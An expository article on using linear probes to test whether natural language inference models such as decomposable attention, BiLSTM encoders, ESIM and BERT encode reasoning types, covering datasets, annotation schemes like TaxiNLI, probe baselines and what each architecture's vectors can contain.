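# Linear Probing of Natural Language Inference Models for Reasoning Types

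## Entailment models, reasoning types and linear probes

Linear probing tests what information a neural network's internal vectors carry. A researcher keeps the trained network unchanged and trains a small classifier to predict some property of the input from those vectors. For natural language inference models, the property is often the kind of reasoning a pair of sentences requires, such as reasoning about negation, quantifiers like "some" or "no", the order of events in time, or knowledge of the world. A successful probe shows that the vectors contain enough information to predict the property, but the model may not use that information. Most of the dispute over probing is about whether it does.

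### The task and its datasets

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding how the truth of one sentence, the premise, bears on the truth of another, the hypothesis. If the premise is true, the hypothesis must be true (entailment), must be false (contradiction), or could be either (neutral). These are the entailment labels, and a model trained to predict them is an entailment model. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) used the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" to explain the task to the people who wrote their data. The premise entails "There are animals outdoors". It contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", since the same dogs cannot run and sit at once. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, because the premise doesn't establish the dogs' age or why they are running.

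A sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific contradicts one about a boat sinking in the Atlantic only if both describe the same scene. Bowman and colleagues therefore used photo captions as premises and had about 2,500 crowdworkers, who did not see the photos, write a new caption for the same photo for each label. The resulting Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI) has 570,152 pairs, with 550,152 for training and 10,000 each for development and testing. The three labels are almost equally common. Four more annotators labelled a tenth of the pairs. The original label and the four new ones all agreed in only 58% of these cases, though at least three of the five agreed in 98%.

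SNLI takes its premises from simple image captions. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, observed that reasoning about time, belief and obligation is too rare in SNLI to affect a model's score. A model trained on SNLI therefore has little opportunity to learn these types of reasoning, which matters when probing for them. Their corpus, MultiNLI, has about 433,000 pairs (392,702 for training, 20,000 for development, 20,000 for testing) from ten genres, including telephone conversations, government reports and fiction. Five of the genres appear only in the development and test sets. Premises average 22 words, compared with 14 in SNLI. *Lost in Inference* (2024) uses both corpora to test large language models.

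### Three things a probe may predict

Studies of "reasoning" in entailment models have probed for three different things, and a result about one does not apply to the others.

The simplest target for a probe is the entailment label itself. Probing each layer for the label shows how early in the model it can be decoded.

A reasoning type is a property of a premise-hypothesis pair, and pairs of the same type can have different labels. *TaxiNLI* (Joshi, Aditya and colleagues, 2020) sorts MultiNLI pairs by reasoning type. One of its quantifier pairs has the premise "Some travelers add Molokai and Lanai to their itineraries" and the hypothesis "No one decides to go to Molokai and Lanai". The label is contradiction because "some" conflicts with "no". If the hypothesis were "At least one traveler plans to see Molokai", the pair would still depend on quantifiers, but the label would be entailment.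 In the negation example, the premise is that Yahoo posts loads of newspaper articles and the hypothesis is that it posts none. A temporal pair contrasts a meeting hoped for around August 12 with an instruction to stay away until December. The hypothesis in the world knowledge example gives a date for Steve Jobs's return to work, which a reader could not check against the premise alone.

The remaining target is an intermediate variable, a quantity that a correct solution would compute on the way to the label. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) built a dataset around one such variable in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*. In this dataset, "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers", while the same two sentences in the opposite order are neutral. Removing "not" from both sentences swaps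 the labels. A short procedure labels every pair correctly. It finds the word that differs, stores whether the premise's word is broader or narrower than the hypothesis's, and reverses the stored relation if "not" is present. Geiger and colleagues call the stored relation *lexrel*. Of their 2,678 pairs, 1,476 lack "not" and 1,202 have it, so the label matches *lexrel* in 55% of pairs and opposes it in the rest. A probe that had learned the label instead of *lexrel* would therefore predict *lexrel* little better than chance.

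Work on large language models also often probes for intermediate variables. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) trains linear probes for the depth of nested brackets, the truth value of a conclusion, and whether an arithmetic step adds, subtracts or multiplies.

The meaning of a successful probe depends on what it is trained to predict. An entailment model must produce a label, so finding the label in its later vectors is unsurprising. The model would also have difficulty labelling the plants-and-flowers pairs without something like *lexrel*, unless it had memorised them. But it could label negation pairs and quantifier pairs correctly without representing the difference between them, so a successful probe for reasoning type is more interesting and also much easier to misread.

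### How a linear probe works

The name and standard formula for linear probes come from Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which studied image classifiers and compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Belinkov's critical review of the method, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), traces the idea to studies from 2015 that trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties.

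The researcher first freezes the model, so that nothing the probe learns can alter it. The next step is to run a set of labelled sentence pairs through the model and record, for each pair, the vector h that appears at one chosen place. These labels give the property under study, say "negation" or "no negation", and the pairs need not be the ones that the model was trained on. Then comes the fitting. The probe computes

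p = softmax(Wh + b)

where W is a table of weights with one row for each class and b holds one number for each class. Wh + b is a list of scores, one per class. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training chooses W and b to make the correct classes as probable as possible. This is a convex problem, meaning that it has no false optimum for the fitting procedure to get stuck in, so a poor result is not just bad luck in training.

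The probe has to be tested on pairs it was not trained on. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) used vectors of 5,120 numbers and a dataset of 750 questions. With so many more dimensions than examples, a linear classifier can fit practically any labels for the training examples, even random ones, so only its accuracy on held-out examples counts as evidence.

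A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline. Belinkov gives the example of a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether this is high or low. The simplest baseline is the majority rate, the score for always guessing the most common class. It is low for entailment labels, at 34% on SNLI and about 36% on MultiNLI, but it can be very high for reasoning types. If one pair in ten depends on negation, a probe that always answers "no negation" is right 90% of the time. Researchers also use stricter baselines, such as probes trained on random labels or on an untrained network.

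To illustrate the arithmetic with an invented example, suppose a model turns each pair into two numbers and produces the following values for four held-out pairs.

| Premise and hypothesis | h | "Not" present | Premise's word | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| holding flowers / holding plants | (−0.9, 1.0) | no | narrower | entailment |
| holding plants / holding flowers | (−1.1, −0.8) | no | broader | neutral |
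| not holding flowers / not holding plants | (1.0, 0.9) | yes | narrower | neutral |
| not holding plants / not holding flowers | (0.8, −1.1) | yes | broader | entailment |

Suppose a probe for "not" has weights (2, 0) for "present" and (−2, 0) for "absent", with b = 0. For the pair in the bottom row, the scores are 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 and −1.6. Since e^1.6 ≈ 4.95 and e^−1.6 ≈ 0.20, the probability of "present" is 4.95 / 5.15, or 0.96. For the pair in the top row, that probability is 0.03. The probe classifies all four pairs correctly, compared with a majority rate of 50%. Moving the weights to the other coordinate, (0, 2) and (0, −2), gives a probe for *lexrel* that also classifies all four pairs correctly.

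The label, however, is not linearly separable. When plotted, the two entailment pairs lie at opposite corners of a square and the two neutral pairs at the other corners, so the best linear probe classifies three of the four pairs correctly.

### Why the classifier is linear

A stronger classifier, such as a network with a hidden layer, could predict the label perfectly. The products of the two numbers in each row are −0.90, 0.88, 0.90 and −0.88, negative exactly where the label is entailment, and the network could learn something equivalent to this multiplication. But the vectors contain only the two numbers, and the probe, not the model, would be combining them. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) warns that a larger probe may "learn the task" itself, in which case its accuracy reveals little about the model. Larger probes also need more labelled data, which is a practical problem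 when people have to label each pair by hand.

A network changes the form of information as it computes, and a linear probe measures one aspect of that form, which is whether a linear boundary can separate the classes. This matters because a classifier's last layer is itself linear and needs classes that can be separated this way. Pimentel and colleagues, as reported by Belinkov, argue that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information the vectors hold about a property. This seems right, but the amount of information is the wrong thing to measure, because the words of a sentence pair already contain everything there is to know about its reasoning type and no later layer can add to it. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference between amount and form with a photograph of a lion and the same photograph printed as raw computer code. The code holds at least as much information,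 but only the picture helps a person who needs to run.

The drawback is that a linear probe's failure is weak evidence that a property is absent. In the example above, the two numbers completely determine the label, but a linear probe still misses it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying network internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore call it a misuse of probing to conclude from low accuracy that a property is not encoded.

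### Three claims

A report that a probe has "found" a reasoning type in an entailment model can mean any of three things, and papers have often slid from one to another:

- The property is decodable: a probe predicts it from the vectors better than a stated baseline does.
- Training on entailment put it there.
- The model uses it: changing how the vectors encode the property changes the entailment decision in the predicted way.

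Each claim needs a different kind of experiment. Held-out accuracy and a baseline are enough to show that a property can be decoded. Showing that training on entailment is responsible requires comparing models with different training, for instance an untrained model or one trained on data that made the property useless. Showing that the model uses the property requires an intervention, which alters the vectors inside the model and measures the effect on its output.

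A probe may decode a property that the model did not learn in training or does not use. Alain and Bengio probed an image network for handwritten digits before training it, and found that its random layers already cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%. Geiger and colleagues trained ESIM, an entailment model that aligns words across the two sentences, only on pairs containing "not". It scored 98.0% on new words when it started from word vectors that other researchers had derived from large amounts of text, and 35.5% without them. The knowledge it needed, such as that flowers are plants, had evidently come from the word vectors rather than the entailment training. Barez and colleagues point out that a vector may also hold a property left over from earlier processing that no later step uses.

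According to Belinkov, early probing studies largely assumed that models use the information probes can decode from them. Few specialists would now defend that assumption. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, sum up the limits of probing with the phrase "Decodability is not causality", and Barez and colleagues recommend probes mainly for generating hypotheses that interventions can test.

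### Older models and a current question

Much of the evidence concerns outdated architectures. Decomposable attention, from 2016, aligns the words of the two sentences, compares the aligned parts and adds up the results. The BiLSTM encoder that Williams and colleagues used as a baseline in 2017 reads each sentence in both directions and averages its outputs for all the words into a single sentence vector. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, outperform both. In Geiger and colleagues' comparison, a BiLSTM scored 81.6% on SNLI, ESIM 87.9%, and BERT, an early transformer, 90.8%.

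The older models are still worth studying because their computation is short enough to write out in full, from word vectors to label. Researchers can work out what a given vector could contain before checking a probe's result against it. Nobody can do the same for Qwen3-14B, the 40-layer language model that Sahoo and colleagues probed in 2026. They asked whether its vectors distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning, a similar question to those about negation or quantifiers but with broader categories. A linear probe at layer 32 told the three types apart with 100% accuracy. But each type came from its own benchmark, and a probe trained to name the benchmark also scored 100%. Because the two sets of labels matched on every question, it is impossible to tell from the accuracy whether the probe had detected the type of reasoning or only the source.

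## How sentence pairs are labelled by reasoning type

Sentence pairs in SNLI and MultiNLI have entailment labels but no reasoning-type labels, so researchers who want to probe an entailment model for negation or temporal reasoning have to get the reasoning labels elsewhere. The probe will learn whatever patterns these reasoning labels follow, including those caused by annotators' habits and mistakes.

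Researchers can annotate existing pairs by having people read each one and decide what reasoning it calls for. They can also convert a dataset built for another task and take the type from that task. Or they can construct new pairs using a rule that determines the type in advance, as Geiger and colleagues did with their plants and flowers.

Converting existing datasets takes the least work of these methods. WNLI, for example, consists of pronoun puzzles rewritten as entailment pairs. In one premise, a cookstove warms the kitchen and the lamplight makes "it" seem even warmer. The hypothesis replaces "it" with "the cookstove", so the pair counts as coreference. The Diverse NLI Collection of 2018 converts a range of tasks in this way. But, as Tarunesh, Aditya and Choudhury (2021) point out in *LoNLI*, even pairs aimed at one kind of reasoning often require several, and a converted pair is labelled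 only with the kind its source task was about.

### TaxiNLI

For TaxiNLI, Joshi and colleagues had people annotate 10,071 MultiNLI pairs, spread evenly over the entailment labels and the ten genres. Most of them (7,728) come from MultiNLI's development data. The scheme has 15 categories in three groups. Each pair gets a yes or no for every category, so it can belong to several or none; the average is 1.6. The examples here are shortened from the paper's definitions and its instructions to annotators.

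| Group | Category | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | Lexical | Anakin was kind | Anakin was cruel |
| | Syntactic | Anakin was an excellent pilot | Anakin's piloting skills were excellent |
| | Factivity | Padme recognized that Anakin was intelligent | Anakin was intelligent |
| Logical | Negation | Laurie has visited Nephi | Laurie didn't visit Nephi |
| | Boolean | Jar Jar and Padme visited only Anakin's house | Jar Jar didn't visit Anakin's shop |
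| | Quantifier | Everyone visited Anakin's home | Padme didn't visit Anakin's home |
| | Conditional | Francisco has been to Potsdam, and if so, Tyrone has been to Pampa | Tyrone has been to Pampa |
| | Comparative | John is taller than Gordon; Mitchell is as tall as John | Gordon is taller than Mitchell |
| | Relational | Jack and his son went to the circus | Jack and a stranger went to the circus |
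| | Spatial | Jack was to the right of Jim, and Jim of John | John was to the left of Jack |
| | Temporal | Jack went to the shop from 8 to 10 | Jack was at the shop at 9:30 |
| | Causal | X shot Y | Y is hurt |
| | Coreference | Jane didn't visit Janette because she didn't want to talk | Jane didn't want to talk |
| Knowledge | World | Barack Obama lived in the White House from 2009 to 2017 | He was president in 2009 |
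| | Taxonomic | Norman hated all musical instruments | Norman loves the piano |

A pair gets a category only if a reader needs that type of reasoning to reach the answer. For example, a pair with "not" in the premise is not labelled as negation if the answer depends on something else. Annotators must therefore judge how they solved each pair, which is harder than spotting a "not".

In a pilot, one annotator labelled about 300 pairs using a manual of definitions, but found the work slow and misread what some definitions were meant to cover. Joshi and colleagues then replaced the manual with a questionnaire and trained two annotators individually, neither of whom needed a background in linguistics or logic. On the questionnaire, annotators first mark the hypothesis as true, false or impossible to judge. They then record whether the reader needed outside knowledge, what kind of unstated reasoning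 step, if any, was necessary, whether words such as "not", "every" or "if" mattered, and finally how the wording of the two sentences differs.

Neutral pairs were hard to label because the hypothesis often has little to do with the premise. For these pairs, annotators used a second questionnaire to record whether the sentences share a topic, a subject and an object, and skipped the category questions when the sentences had too little in common. The absence of any category therefore suggests that a pair is neutral. It is unclear how many pairs this affects, because the paper describes the screening in two slightly different ways. Of the 3,201 neutral pairs, 877 share a subject and 2,843 share an object.

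Both annotators labelled an overlapping set of 600 pairs. Their average agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.226. Kappa compares the observed rate of agreement with the rate expected by chance:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Kappa is 0 when annotators agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. If two annotators each assigned a category to 10% of pairs, they would agree on 82% of pairs by chance (0.1² + 0.9²) and on 86% with a kappa of 0.226. In nearly all of the pairs they agreed on, neither would have assigned the category. When one annotator assigned it, the other would do so only about 30% of the time.

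The paper's other measure divides the number of categories that both annotators chose for a pair by the number that either chose. If one annotator picks lexical and negation and the other picks negation and quantifier, the overlap is one third. The average was 0.241. Both figures are low, though Joshi and colleagues call the agreement reasonable. Agreement was lowest for the syntactic, relational and world knowledge categories, and syntactic is one of the largest. Apparently only one person labelled each pair outside the 600 shared ones.

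The annotators' disagreement about reasoning types does not seem to come from carelessness, since their entailment judgements matched MultiNLI's 86.7% of the time. Some of the categories also overlap. The paper gives the change from "my sister" to "my sibling" as an example of relational reasoning and the change from a pansy to a flower as an example of taxonomic reasoning, although a sister is a kind of sibling just as a pansy is a kind of flower. The annotators reported that a changed name seemed to fall between lexical and coreference, and that they had at first classed a changed number, such as 2000 for 5000, under quantifiers.

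Labels this noisy limit how well any probe can score, so a poor result may be due to the labels rather than the model's vectors. A good result can also be misleading, because if an annotator tends to tick "negation" whenever "not" appears, a probe can score well by detecting that word.

The categories also differ greatly in size. Lexical and syntactic pairs are common, while relational, spatial and taxonomic pairs are rare. Joshi and colleagues report nine taxonomic entailments, seven contradictions and three neutral pairs, 19 in total. A classifier that always answers "not taxonomic" is therefore right 99.8% of the time. Counting how many of the 19 a probe finds would be more informative, but 19 is too few to measure this well, especially after setting some aside for training. This is unfortunate because "taxonomic" covers the relation between flowers and plants, which Geiger and colleagues'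 *lexrel* records.

Finally, the types correlate with the entailment labels. Many of the syntactic pairs are entailments, and many of the negation pairs are contradictions. Many neutral pairs count as causal because their hypothesis adds a motive that the premise does not establish, for instance that Nelson Rockefeller targeted Roosevelt to gain political favour. A probe that picked up only the entailment label would therefore predict these types with some success, unless the researcher corrected for the correlation.

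### Accuracy by category and pictures of the layers

Joshi and colleagues used TaxiNLI to compare the accuracy of four entailment models, and did not train probes on it. The models were Naive Bayes, which treats a pair as a bag of words; ESIM; BERT; and RoBERTa, a later and larger transformer. On MultiNLI's development pairs from familiar genres, they scored 51.5%, 72.3%, 84.7% and 92.3% respectively. BERT's gains over Naive Bayes were largest on lexical and syntactic pairs. On relational pairs, ESIM barely improved on Naive Bayes, and BERT did not improve on it by much. RoBERTa beat Naive Bayes and ESIM by wide margins that varied by category. BERT's accuracy also dropped sharply on taxonomic pairs, but this finding rests on at most 19 pairs.

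They then fitted a regression to predict whether BERT would classify a pair correctly, given its categories and the lengths of its sentences. Syntactic, negation and spatial pairs appeared easier, while conditional, relational, causal and coreference pairs appeared harder. Of these seven categories, only syntactic, negation and causal had statistically significant coefficients, so the evidence for the other four is weak. The coefficients for boolean and world knowledge were also significant. Even the negation result does not show that BERT reasons well about negation, because if most negation pairs are contradictions, a model could do well on them by predicting "contradiction" whenever a sentence contains "not".

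The paper's closest analysis to probing is a series of plots of BERT's and RoBERTa's layers. Joshi and colleagues took both models after training on entailment and condensed each layer's output for a sentence pair into a single vector. They plotted these vectors in two dimensions with t-SNE, which tries to keep close neighbours close, and coloured the points by category. Lexical pairs separated from the others by layer 2 in both models. Syntactic pairs and the logical categories emerged around layer 6 in BERT and layer 19 in RoBERTa, at about the same depth as clusters for the entailment labels. Most categories had visibly separated by the last few layers. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the models implicitly capture the categories.

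However, nobody fitted a classifier to test the visible clusters, so there is no held-out accuracy and no baseline to compare it with. A t-SNE map also distorts the space in ways that matter for a linear probe. In the invented four-pair example above, adding many similar pairs around each point would produce four separate clusters, each with a single entailment label, but a linear probe would still get only three quarters of the labels right. Conversely, a property that accounts for little of the variation between vectors may be perfectly decodable but not visible on the map.

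The categories also correlate with the entailment labels, which makes the plots harder to interpret. In the later layers, the syntactic pairs lie almost entirely inside the entailment cloud. The model may represent syntactic rewording itself, or it may represent only entailment, with the syntactic pairs appearing there because most of them are entailments. The plots would look the same in both cases. The lexical cluster at layer 2 does not have this problem, since it forms before the entailment labels separate. But lexical pairs are by definition those whose two sentences are almost identical, so the early layers may only be encoding how many words the sentences share.

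### Other sets of categories

TaxiNLI's categories are one choice among many. AL Jallad, Ghneim and Rebdawi (2025), in *Survey of NLU Benchmarks Diagnosing Linguistic Phenomena*, found no agreed list of categories or names for them. The schemes they review go back to FraCaS, a set of 346 inference problems from 1996. For example, Bentivogli and colleagues put negation under syntax in 2010, TaxiNLI puts it under logic, and the Chinese benchmark CLUE gives it a category of its own, with another for double negation. Two probes for "negation" based on different schemes may therefore detect different things.

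The best-known diagnostic set has 1,104 pairs and belongs to GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. *GLUE* (2018) calls its categories "just one lens" and advises against comparing one model's scores across them, because the mix of examples in each category is somewhat arbitrary. The same applies to probes, so a higher probe score for quantifiers than for world knowledge does not show that a model encodes quantifiers better. Some of GLUE's pairs are well suited to probing. "Everyone has a set of principles to live by" entails the same sentence with "someone" and contradicts the one with "no one". When the "someone" sentence is the premise and the "everyone" sentence is the hypothesis, the label is neutral. These pairs all have the quantifier type but different labels, so the type does not reveal the label.

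In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) used expert annotation instead of a questionnaire. One linguist with ten years' experience spent several hundred hours tagging 3,200 pairs with 40 types, using a tag only where the phenomenon contributes to the entailment label. They describe agreement with a second expert on a subset as relatively high. The pairs are unusual because people wrote them to fool particular models over three rounds. Numerical reasoning fell from 40.8% of pairs in the first round to 20.3% in the third, probably in part because the later models had trained on the earlier rounds and were harder to fool with numbers. Even with expert annotation, the tags still correlate with the entailment labels. About half the pairs tagged "reasoning", which covers plausibility and outside facts, are neutral.

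Constructing pairs avoids this tie because the designer chooses the labels. LoNLI has 363 templates and about 363,000 pairs. It keeps most of TaxiNLI's categories and adds numerical reasoning and two kinds of unstated meaning, for a total of 17 categories. One template states that two people come from two countries "respectively". The label is entailment or contradiction depending on which country the hypothesis assigns to the first person, but the type is boolean in both cases. Tarunesh and colleagues balanced the set so that the word "not" does not predict contradiction, and they criticise TaxiNLI for keeping any biases in MultiNLI.

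*Trusting RoBERTa over BERT* (Tarunesh, Aditya and Choudhury, 2021) tested models on an earlier version with 194 templates. BERT fell from 84.5% on MultiNLI to 59.4% on the templates, and RoBERTa from 90.2% to 68.2%. Both scored 67% on negation, although it had been among BERT's easier categories in TaxiNLI. On spatial reasoning, which had also seemed easy, BERT scored 53% and RoBERTa 36%. These results suggest that BERT did well on negation in TaxiNLI partly because negation is associated with contradiction. However, the template sentences also differ from MultiNLI's, which could explain part of the fall.

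Reasoning types assigned by template also have weaknesses. Two annotators checked the entailment labels of 970 pairs with good agreement (kappa 0.81), but this check did not cover the reasoning types. Tarunesh and colleagues acknowledge that some templates need more than one type of reasoning. Comparing distances between cities, for example, is both spatial and numerical. The earlier version had only two templates for conditionals and three for relational reasoning, most of them filled in a thousand times with different names. If the same template supplies both training and test pairs, a probe can succeed by recognising the sentence frame. Holding out whole templates would prevent this, but for conditionals it would leave only one template for training.

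### Does a type belong to the pair or to the reader?

All these schemes assume that a pair calls for certain kinds of reasoning, whoever reads it. *LITEX* (2025) drops that assumption and classifies the explanations people give for an entailment label. It uses 1,002 SNLI pairs, each with three written explanations, and sorts the explanations into eight categories, such as word meaning, logical conflict, missing information and background knowledge. Two annotators agreed closely on a separate sample, with a kappa of 0.862. The scheme is not directly comparable with TaxiNLI's, since each explanation gets exactly one category, but the contrast with 0.226 suggests that people can recognise a kind of reasoning once it is written down and struggle to say which kind a pair requires when they see no explanation.

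For 613 of the 1,002 pairs (61.2%), the explanations fell into more than one category even though they all justified the same label. Among entailments, the share was 78%. In one pair, the premise is that a person stands outside with a pile of coconuts on the ground, and the hypothesis is that the person is near a pile of coconuts. One explanation, classed as word meaning, was that "with" a pile implies "near" it. Another, classed as background knowledge, was that a person who is with the coconuts on the ground is near them. These explanations are almost the same, so some of the variation probably comes from how people phrase their reasons rather than how they reason.

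Phrasing probably doesn't explain all of it, because individual readers have consistent preferences. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the same categories to two sets of MultiNLI pairs for which each annotator chose a label and explained it. On the same 115 pairs, 54% of one annotator's explanations appealed to background knowledge of how the world usually works, compared with 16% of another's. When all four annotators in a group chose the same label, any two of their explanations shared a category 76% of the time in one dataset and 62% in the other. In one pair, the hypothesis gives a different phone number from the premise. Three annotators called it a contradiction for different reasons: the numbers conflict, a businessman probably has only one contact number, and the correct number is another one.

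One response is to keep only the categories that annotators agree on. In *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022), Jiang and de Marneffe classified the reasons why people disagree about entailment labels. They allowed several categories per pair and, where two annotators had worked on the same pair, kept only the categories both had chosen. A probe trained on labels like these would at least have a more stable target. In TaxiNLI, though, only the 600 pairs with two annotators could be filtered this way, and most of their categories would disappear because the average overlap is 0.241.

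For natural pairs, a reasoning type is more like a report of how one reader reached the label. An entailment model may reach the same label another way, so a probe's failure to find the annotated type does not show that the model solved the pair badly. Even when a probe finds the type, it shows only that the vectors predict an annotator's judgement. This is less of a concern for constructed pairs, because a rule sets their type.

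## What a probe can read in decomposable attention and BiLSTM models

A probe can find only information that a model's vectors contain. For the older entailment models, a few formulas describe the whole computation from word vectors to label, so a researcher can work out some of a probe's results before training it. For instance, the formulas show that one well-known model holds no information about word order, even if a probe on it seems to detect temporal or comparative reasoning well.

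### Decomposable attention

Parikh, Täckström and colleagues (2016) argued in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* that a model can often judge entailment without representing either sentence as a whole. In their example, the premise is that Bob is in his room but cannot sleep because of the thunder and lightning outside. A model can infer "Bob is awake" just by matching "Bob" with "Bob" and "cannot sleep" with "awake". It can detect that "It is sunny outside" contradicts the premise just by matching "thunder and lightning" with "sunny".

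The decomposable attention model starts from pretrained word vectors and reduces each from 300 dimensions to 200. We write the premise's vectors as a₁, a₂, … and the hypothesis's as b₁, b₂, …. Each sentence also begins with an added "NULL" word, so that a word with no counterpart in the other sentence has something to align with. The computation has three steps.

**Attend.** A small network F transforms each word vector, and a dot product scores how well a premise word matches a hypothesis word:

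eᵢⱼ = F(aᵢ) · F(bⱼ)

For each premise word, a softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to one. The weighted average of the hypothesis's word vectors is the phrase aligned with that word:

βᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ bⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)

The same calculation in the other direction gives αⱼ, the part of the premise aligned with hypothesis word j.

**Compare.** A second network, G, takes each word together with its aligned phrase and produces a comparison vector:

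cᵢ = G(aᵢ, βᵢ) and dⱼ = G(bⱼ, αⱼ)

**Aggregate.** The model adds up the comparison vectors for each sentence, and a third network, H, computes a score for each label from the two sums:

v₁ = Σᵢ cᵢ, v₂ = Σⱼ dⱼ, scores = H(v₁, v₂)

This basic version scored 86.3% on SNLI with 382,000 parameters, not counting the word vectors. An LSTM-based model with the same accuracy had 3.4 million. Parikh and colleagues also tried adding "intra-sentence attention", which gives each word a second vector, a weighted average of the word vectors in its own sentence. The weights depend partly on the distance and direction between two words, though all distances above ten words share one value. This version scored 86.8% with 582,000 parameters.

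Some of the errors that Parikh and colleagues published involve word order. In one pair, the premise has horses pulling a carriage that holds people and a dog, and the hypothesis has the horses riding in a carriage pulled by a dog. Both versions of the model answered "entailment", while two competing models correctly answered "contradiction". Both versions also accepted that "A band watches the fans play" follows from "A band playing with fans watching", and that "Three women are at a bar" follows from a sentence about two women at a bar. The competitors made the same mistakes on these two pairs even though they process words in context, so a model can evidently have access to word order and still get such a pair wrong.

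### BiLSTM sentence encoders

An LSTM reads a sentence one word at a time and updates a running state at each word. A BiLSTM runs one LSTM from left to right and another from right to left, then joins their states at each word:

hₜ = [forward state at word t; backward state at word t]

Each word state can therefore reflect the words on both sides and their order. The classifier takes a vector of fixed size, so the encoder then pools the word states into a single sentence vector. It can keep the last state from each direction, average all the states, or take the highest value in each coordinate (max pooling).

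How a BiLSTM's states are combined into a sentence vector has a large effect on accuracy. Conneau, Kiela and colleagues (2017), in *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data*, trained several encoders on SNLI with 4,096-dimensional sentence vectors. Max pooling scored 84.5% and averaging 78.2%. Keeping the last states scored 80.9%, although that encoder used GRUs, a close relative of the LSTM. They also counted how often each word supplied the maximum. The counts were fairly even in an untrained encoder, but after training they were concentrated on the words that carried most of the meaning.

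The encoder produces a vector u for the premise and v for the hypothesis, working on each sentence separately, so nothing in u depends on the hypothesis. The two sentences first meet in a combined vector:

m = [u; v; u − v; u ∗ v]

Here ∗ multiplies matching coordinates, the first number in u by the first in v and so on. This combination comes from *Natural Language Inference by Tree-Based Convolution and Heuristic Matching* (Mou, Men and colleagues, 2015), which used an encoder that worked on parse trees. Williams and colleagues used the same combination for their BiLSTM baseline, while Conneau and colleagues used the absolute difference |u − v| instead of u − v. In both BiLSTM models, a small network with a hidden layer then predicts the label from m.

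### ESIM and the places for a probe

ESIM, which Chen, Ling and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference*, combines the two designs. *Interpreting Recurrent and Attention-Based Neural Models* (2018), a case study of ESIM, divides it into input encoding, attention and inference. A BiLSTM first encodes each sentence, and the model aligns the resulting word states instead of bare word vectors. It joins each state to its aligned phrase, their difference and their product, and passes the results through a second BiLSTM. It then applies average and max pooling to each sentence and feeds the pooled vectors to a classifier.

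ESIM scored 88.0% on SNLI with 4.3 million parameters. When Chen and colleagues replaced its first BiLSTM with a network that processes each word separately, accuracy fell to 86.3%, the same as basic decomposable attention.

A researcher can attach a probe at any of these places:

| Model | Place | What the vector can depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention (basic) | Word vector aᵢ | One word |
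| | Comparison vector cᵢ or dⱼ | One word and the other sentence's words, in any order |
| | Sums v₁ and v₂ | Both sentences' words, in any order |
| | Hidden layers of H | Both sentences' words, in any order |
| BiLSTM encoder | Word state hₜ | One sentence, including its order |
| | Sentence vector u or v | One sentence, including its order |
| | Combined vector m | Both sentences, including their order |
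| | Classifier's hidden layer | Both sentences, including their order |
| ESIM | First BiLSTM's word states | One sentence, including its order |
| | Word states joined to aligned phrases | Both sentences, including their order |
| | Second BiLSTM's word states | Both sentences, including their order |
| | Pooled vector | Both sentences, including their order |
| | Classifier's hidden layer | Both sentences, including their order |

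A reasoning type belongs to a pair of sentences, so several of these places are awkward to probe for it. The vector u encodes only the premise, so a probe on u alone may detect "some" and predict the quantifier type, but it cannot detect whether the hypothesis contains a conflicting "no". The number of word vectors varies with sentence length, so the researcher has to pool them before training a probe on whole pairs, which adds a step that is not part of the model.

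Researchers can also inspect the attention weights without a probe. *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (2019) describes a version of decomposable attention trained to set most of these weights to exactly zero. With 8.5% of the weights above zero, it scored 85.5% on SNLI, compared with 86.5% for an ordinary version. The nonzero weights show which words the model aligned, but not what G then computed from them.

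### Reordered words give identical sums

Shuffling the words of the hypothesis does not change the comparison vectors cᵢ or the vector v₂. Each βᵢ is a weighted sum over those words, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so every βᵢ stays the same, and so does every cᵢ. Each hypothesis word keeps its own αⱼ and dⱼ, so shuffling only reorders the dⱼ, and their sum v₂ stays the same. Shuffling the premise has no effect either, by the same argument.

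Basic decomposable attention therefore produces exactly the same v₁ and v₂ for these two pairs:

- "John is taller than Gordon" with the hypothesis "John is taller than Gordon"
- "John is taller than Gordon" with the hypothesis "Gordon is taller than John"

One is an entailment and the other a contradiction, but no probe on the sums or on H's hidden layers can separate them, not even a large nonlinear one trained on unlimited data.

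A probe for comparative reasoning could still do well on natural pairs from this model, because words such as "taller" and "than" are common in comparative pairs and rare elsewhere. The same is true of "before" and "after" in temporal pairs and of "left" and "right" in spatial ones. With most models, we can only suspect that a probe relies on such words, but in basic decomposable attention they must explain any success on a type that depends on order, because the sums contain nothing else that could distinguish the pairs.

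This makes decomposable attention useful as a control. If a probe for temporal reasoning scores as well on decomposable attention as on a BiLSTM, the score is not evidence that the BiLSTM represents the order of events.

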